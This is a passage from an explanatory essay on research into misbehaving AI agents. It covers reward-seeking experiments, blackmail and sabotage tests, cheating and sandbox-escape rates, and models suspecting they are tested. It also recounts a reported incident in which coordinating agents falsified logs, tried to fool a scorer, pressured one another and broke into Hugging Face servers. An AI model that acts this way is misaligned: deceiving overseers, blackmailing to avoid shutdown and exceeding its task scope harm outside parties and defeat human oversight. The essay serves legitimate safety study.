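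Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumptions also fit today's agents poorly. They assumed that nobody would tell the language model that its output controlled an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead. Developers now train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they can use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested using reinforcement learning only for narrow skills, such as operating a particular tool. When developers use it to reward success on whole tasks, the reward is again an imperfect proxy for what they want, and the model may learn habits that conflict with its written goal.

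The third assumption was that a model couldn't keep a long-term plan secret, because it would have to store the plan in the agent's readable memory. But agents can falsify records. Lu and Bengio report that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 developed ways to make a log show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading even without a plan to deceive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which hints in the instructions influenced two language models' answers but the models' explanations didn't mention the hints. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, partly because they expected designers to avoid biased instructions and partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reason is weaker for agents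 that read websites and messages from other agents, because their designers don't control that content.

Still, readable reasoning can give a useful warning. In the lead-up to the same OpenAI incident, one agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of its task, then decided to continue because other agents were doing it. A supervisor who read this in time could have stopped the agent. To catch an agent whose written reasoning hid its plan, the supervisor would also need a record of actions that the agent couldn't alter.

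## Experiments on AI models trained and tested as agents

The safeguards an agent needs, if any, depend partly on what its training has taught it to pursue. Researchers can't read a goal directly from a neural network, so they train models in known ways, put them in situations where different goals would lead to different actions, and observe what the models do.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

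Langosco and colleagues published the coin experiment in 2022 as part of one of the early studies of *goal misgeneralisation*. This happens when an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend. While the coin was at the end of the level, going for the coin and going for the end earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the agent's score which of the two it had learned.

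The problem also occurs outside games. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a system for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than whether it showed signs of the disease. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect more systematically by putting agents through more than 100 different training sequences and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the environments strongly influenced how the agents behaved in new ones.

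The coin agent was trained only on its game. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and test language models, so it could learn the goal of satisfying whatever scores its work, which the coin agent could not.

### Following the grader

Developers train many models with a *grader*, an automated process that scores outputs, for example by running tests on code the model writes. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

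Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a coding model might decide not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice. It would then be seeking reward while doing what its developers wanted.

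This second case shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. A model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling a model in its instructions that the grader rewards something else doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs about what its grader prefers. They described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers used a language model to turn the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of the model on these. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the model follows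 its grader, each copy should write in the style it was trained to associate with the grader.

Both sets of documents had to describe two parties who disagreed. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote in the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

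They then applied it to *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from different stages of training of OpenAI's o3 model. This training run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents instead put users, leadership and the law in conflict with one another, the checkpoints' behaviour changed much less over the run.

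In another experiment, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest and then found that it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first column as in the second. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. Someone who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the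 model valued keeping its word.

Training a model to cheat strengthened its tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The results concern only coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, not the o3 model that OpenAI released. The trend over the training run was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something about the documents favoured one party for reasons unrelated to the model's goal.

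vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment as a course project with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the amount and kind of reinforcement learning may matter a great deal. But it does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning on coding tasks makes a model follow its grader.

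### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of which habits training selects could help explain the difference between the two models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

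An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that at first 1% of attempts in each environment use a trick that works only there, and 0.01% work out what the grader rewards, a strategy that works everywhere. Each round of training in an environment multiplies the ratio of each successful strategy to ordinary attempts by 1.2. After 40 rounds in one environment, about 93% of attempts use the trick and about 1% use the general strategy. If developers instead spread the 40 rounds evenly over ten environments, each trick is reinforced in only four rounds, while the general strategy is reinforced in all 40. About 13% of attempts in each environment then use the general strategy and about 2% use the local trick.

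*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. The outcomes of both this model and the invented example depend on assuming that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments. A real model might be good at guessing what a coding grader rewards but bad at guessing what makes an essay score well.

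If the prediction is right, it complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to train the model in more varied situations. The coin agent's designers could have moved the coin around during training, so that heading for the end of the level stopped earning the reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores just as well in the new situations as one that does what its developers intend. The added variety helps only if the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing and the developers find out.

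### Does good conduct carry over to new situations?

Most released models also receive training meant to make them behave well, but they may do so only in situations like those in the training.

Anthropic has tested how its Claude models act in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails him to stop the wipe. Two similar tests give a model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation.

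In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause. Nearly all of the earlier models' safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. The researchers concluded that a model placed in an unfamiliar role as an agent fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

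They then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct on the three tests.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | 3% |
| About three times as many of these | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

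The last result is the most interesting because the training looks much less like the tests and needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above. The AI in these examples gives advice and never faces a temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

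Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but didn't improve the audit results, while training on advice improved both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations. This resembles an agent optimising a proxy, with a safety test as the proxy. Once developers train a model on situations like those in a test, a good score on that test is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

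The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Making these tasks more varied also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the safety training, the model's behavior on the tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. So variety can improve conduct when the grader rewards good conduct, even if it also makes learning what graders reward more useful to the model.

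In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that examples alone do not fully determine a model's values. They trained models first on documents about how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. A developer who checked only how well each model had learned the examples could miss this difference.

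Similar results have come from outside Anthropic. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility led to broad improvements on other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. Training on about 51,000 attempts was enough to improve gpt-oss-20b in subject areas that the training had left out, and it made the model harder to talk into adopting a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

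Researchers are also using AI to look for better training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that try to fix another model's faults, one at a time. The agents propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, test it and try again. They worked on ten faults, including deception and flattery. Their best methods reduced these faults, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents relied on existing public tests for all ten faults to track their progress, so they couldn't work this way on a fault that nobody has learned to measure.

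Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging about alignment training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on reasons carried over better than training on examples, which they measured on only a few tests and one broader audit. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of attempts, including less successful ones, but it is not a measured rate.

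### How often current models misbehave

In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat, though none had instructions to do so, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A second model checks the full record of each run, including the written reasoning, for violations. Some of the reasoning showed that the tested model knew the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview treated some violations as acceptable exceptions.

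AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cases, so its rates are lower bounds. If a monitor missed a quarter of the runs with cheating and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 4%.

Gray Swan, a security startup, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which compares how often different companies' agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
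|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In a narrower test, Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. About 20 runs of each model would usually be enough to detect the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Reliably telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 120,000 runs of each, so the two newer models are best treated as equal on this test.

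These rates don't directly predict how often a model would misbehave in real use. Researchers often choose scenarios in which cheating is tempting or easy. A model helping to run a power grid may rarely face such temptations on an ordinary day, but it may also face one that no researcher thought of.

### Capability and misconduct

In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the strongest public models, cheated least. Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox far less often than its predecessor, and blackmail disappeared from Anthropic's test as its models improved. These results don't fit the pattern that might be expected if capable agents tend to pursue their goals by any means available, in which the most capable models would behave worst.

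Other evidence points the opposite way. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Grader-following also increased during o3's training. The o3 result is particularly informative because it follows one model through a single run without safety training, while comparisons between released models mix the effects of capability with those of each company's safety work.

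The simplest explanation that fits all these results is that training for capability can encourage misconduct and that safety training can more than offset this, at least on the behaviour that tests measure. If so, two models with similar abilities can behave very differently. A low rate of misconduct in one company's model is therefore no reason to expect a low rate in another's.

A falling rate doesn't guarantee falling harm either. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, a more capable model could do more damage and be harder to catch. If the rate fell by half while the average damage per violation rose tenfold, expected damage would be five times as high.

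### A wrong goal or plain inconsistency?

A failure rate also doesn't show why an agent fails. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time. The first fails at random on any task, while the second always fails on the same 10% of tasks because its goal is different on those tasks. If the electricity company gives every task to two separate copies of an agent and compares their work, both copies of the first agent will fail on only 1% of tasks. Both copies of the second will fail on 10%, probably in the same way, so the company probably won't detect those failures by comparing their work.

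The theorems about fixed goals concern the second kind of agent. For the first kind, the main danger is accidents, and ordinary engineering methods such as repeated checks are much more useful.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misconduct of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like that of a system trying to score well. Its examples include writing code that recognises particular tests and playing down problems in finished work. The experiments on o3 offer some support for this description. The late checkpoint's rate of breaking promises fell from 87% to 9% when only its beliefs about who wanted what had changed, so it was not breaking them at random. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on those beliefs.

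But consistently trying to get a high score on a coding task is very different from pursuing one plan for months. A model might seek reward reliably within each task but have no aim that lasts from one task to the next. Or it might begin a long task with a clear aim and drift away from it. To test for a lasting aim, researchers could run the same long task many times, change one belief or instruction partway through, and see whether the later failures all shift in the same direction. If a hidden aim is causing the failures, different runs should reach similar results by different routes, rather than the scattered results that random errors would produce.

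### What a low rate can establish

Even perfect test results cannot rule out rare failures, as with the self-driving car. If a test finds no violations in *n* independent runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A model with no violations in 1,000 runs might therefore still commit as many as about 3,000 in a million tasks.

Testing an agent thousands of times in each of 25 scenarios gives strong evidence about its behavior in those scenarios, but much weaker evidence about all the situations it might meet. Even if the agent behaved well in all 25, and researchers had drawn them at random from real use, more than one situation in ten could still trigger misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say their results do not guarantee that Opus 4.5 is safe in every situation.

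The other difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

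Suppose a model passes 1,000 runs without a violation but suspects a test in 96% of them. These results don't show whether suspicion affects its behaviour. If it doesn't, the model's true rate of misconduct is probably below 0.3%. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and its rate of misconduct when it suspects nothing could be as high as 7%.

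A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. A model with good values would behave well whether or not it suspected a test, and one that also suspects tests during real work might behave well there for the same reason it does in the laboratory. Suspicion can even make a model look worse, because some unrealistic scenarios may lead it to treat the situation as fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues think happened in the blackmail test.

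Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down the important parts. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Højmark and colleagues report that a tool that examines the network's internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs in which neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Lindsey's team now prioritizes such tools, which could let researchers check whether a model that behaved well thought it was being tested.

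## The record of agents acting in the real world

Agents now do enough work outside the laboratory for people to judge them by their results. According to records from 2026, Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into another company's servers.

### Driverless cars

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

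This record is possible in large part because the task is narrow. A car can do little besides steer, brake and accelerate, and it can usually reduce the danger by slowing down or pulling over. Injury crashes are easy to recognise and common enough to count, and the number per mile driven can be compared with that of human drivers. One crash also does limited damage, so a company can start with a few cars and add more as the evidence improves.

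The record provides much weaker evidence about very rare events. About 1.2 Americans die in traffic crashes per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record without a single death would be only moderately strong evidence that the fleet is safer than average, because a fleet no safer than average would have about a 4% chance of achieving it.

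On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

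The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a fleet can have an excellent average and still handle an unusual situation badly. Several cars also made the same mistake, which is likely when they all run the same software.

A general agent lacks most of what made Waymo's record possible. Nobody can list everything a coding agent might do, and its tasks vary too much to be measured in a simple unit like the mile. Some of the harm it causes may stay hidden for months, as with the loosened thresholds on the power grid. A developer could still build a record for one job at a time. The electricity company could let an agent maintain part of its network and compare outages there with outages in the part its engineers maintain. The record would cover only that job, and the company would have to rebuild some of it whenever it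 switched to a new model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed no other method. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the given weakness.

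OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let some of them run for days. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they did not stay isolated. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

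On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon had a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they put most of their effort into making their success look legitimate. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting it.

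One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. To get results that might help the others, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. The agents agreed on ways to veto one another's plans, though these didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

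The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the effort to fool the scorer. The agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. They got into the company's systems on 11 July, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

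Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day and announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

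### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table lists some of the reasons they found, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
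| To gain access or credentials that might be useful to many agents | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of the 100 was to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something worth sharing.

The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had concluded the attack was part of it. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but continued to explore them. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that it would be manipulation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road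 ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. It carried on when another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people.

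This partly fits the argument about instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought access that might be useful for many purposes, though nobody had rewarded them for gathering it in that test. But they sought it to pass a test, and the investigators found little sign that they planned beyond the test or tried to take power from people.

### How far the evidence goes

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. Most of the others probably never found the board, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had.

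About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and they were reading the same messages, so the 533 agents were not 533 independent tests. A single quirk of that model's training could explain why nearly all of them joined. The figure is strong evidence of how this model behaved in these conditions, but much weaker evidence about other models.

The agents' stated reasons are less certain than the size of the attack. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also lacked the time to check the classifications in the table carefully. The experiments on hints and explanations also showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

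The investigation also depended on OpenAI, which chose the period to study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

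### Training, tasks, safeguards and containment

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio argues that the root of the problem is training. Models learn to imitate human writing, which reflects its writers' goals, and after reinforcement learning they continue to act as if rewards were still coming. He therefore suggests predicting their behaviour by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Such an agent would cooperate with others whose goals overlapped with its own. Bengio uses "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism and doesn't claim that the models are conscious. He expects such misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles they use to train them.

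OpenAI's review of its training supports much of this account. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the agents were generalising from other training tasks that had taught them to work together.

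The agents' sacrifices fit less well with the idea that each was trying to maximise its own reward. Some reasoned that their own chances of success were close to zero, so they had little to lose. But others helped even though they knew they would not benefit. A learned habit of cooperation explains this better than a calculation about reward. The evidence therefore gives more support to Bengio's general claim that training produced the behaviour than to the idea that the agents were rationally seeking reward.

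OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the circumstances. It attributes what happened to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

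The description "rare" is harder to accept. Impossible requests are common in ordinary work, and an engineer might well ask the grid agent to prevent outages that no software change could prevent. Similar behaviour had already appeared during training. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others began to leave their own notes.

Scientific American describes similar behaviour by another company's agent, based on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions on the open internet during a test by AISI. The agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, created fake online identities and tried to pressure one of the maintainers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* considers this incident together with the Hugging Face attack and one that Anthropic reported, and finds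 a worrying similarity in how the agents behaved. Faulty tasks help explain why the Hugging Face attack happened when it did, but not why agents from two companies acted against outsiders while trying to complete a task.

The third explanation is missing safeguards. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. In tests after the incident, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested it only on the kind of test that had already gone wrong. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, ten still would, and in July a single agent started the main message board.

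The fourth explanation is weak containment, made worse by slow reactions. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a service they shared. OpenAI's repair of the service erased an earlier message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had built a new board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

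Better containment would have stopped this attack, but Cotra doubts it can be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that if they have the same motives, they will look for any remaining holes.

All four explanations can be true, since removing any one cause might have prevented the attack, but they predict different things. If faulty tasks were the main cause, better tests should largely solve the problem. If training was the main cause, agents will find other routes when developers close one. The return of the message board within a day of the restart favours the training explanation. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt it came from a model trained while the earlier board was in use, so they may have learned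 during training that such boards were useful.

### Counting incidents

A single attack can't show whether misconduct is becoming more common. To find out, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents related to *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

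There were 4.9 times as many reported incidents in the last month as in the first. There were only 1.7 times as many posts discussing scheming, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If reporting grew in line with interest, actual incidents would still have increased by a factor of about 2.9. But people may also have been giving agents more work. If the number of tasks tripled over the same period, the number of incidents per task would have stayed about the same.

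The think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded over 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The Hugging Face attack also became public in July, which may have made users more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour by their own agents.

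This way of counting also misses many incidents. A user can't report a deception that succeeded, and companies rarely post their agents' mistakes on X. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, where no ordinary user could have seen it. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this isn't a rate of misconduct, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) supports using public sources because they let independent researchers look for loss of control without access to a company's records, but it accepts that they have "real limits".

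METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what the agent did to conceal this, and 25 cases involve both. The catalogue is useful for seeing how agents misbehave, but not for estimating how often, because it includes only cases that someone has documented.

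The courts may soon examine a third list of incidents. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. That count comes from one side of a lawsuit and covers one company, so it can't be compared with the counts in the other two lists.

None of the three counts includes the number of tasks agents carried out, which would serve the same purpose as Waymo's miles, so nobody can tell whether 300 cases in a month is a high rate or a low one. Developers have much of this information and could publish serious incidents per million tasks, broken down by type of work. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the observatory has called on developers to monitor and disclose serious incidents. OpenAI took a step in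 this direction in September, when it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

### How developers responded

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the internal model that had driven it and locked away the model's parameters. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened the security of its research systems. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

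Many of the permanent changes concern containment and detection. OpenAI is isolating agents more strictly from the internet and its internal networks. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

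Half an hour is a great improvement, but the rule helps only if the monitor raises an alert. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. OpenAI's monitoring depends heavily on written reasoning. It would have worked well in July, when the agents wrote openly about their plans, but would work less well with models that write down less of their reasoning.

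OpenAI is also changing its training. It now rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and for asking about it or stopping safely, and it is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes directly address two causes of the July attack, but they keep the method Bengio blames, since a grader still decides which behaviour to reward and can still miss some kinds of cheating. Training aimed at a known failure may not carry over to other situations, as Anthropic's experiments showed. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one and says it is looking for more general techniques.

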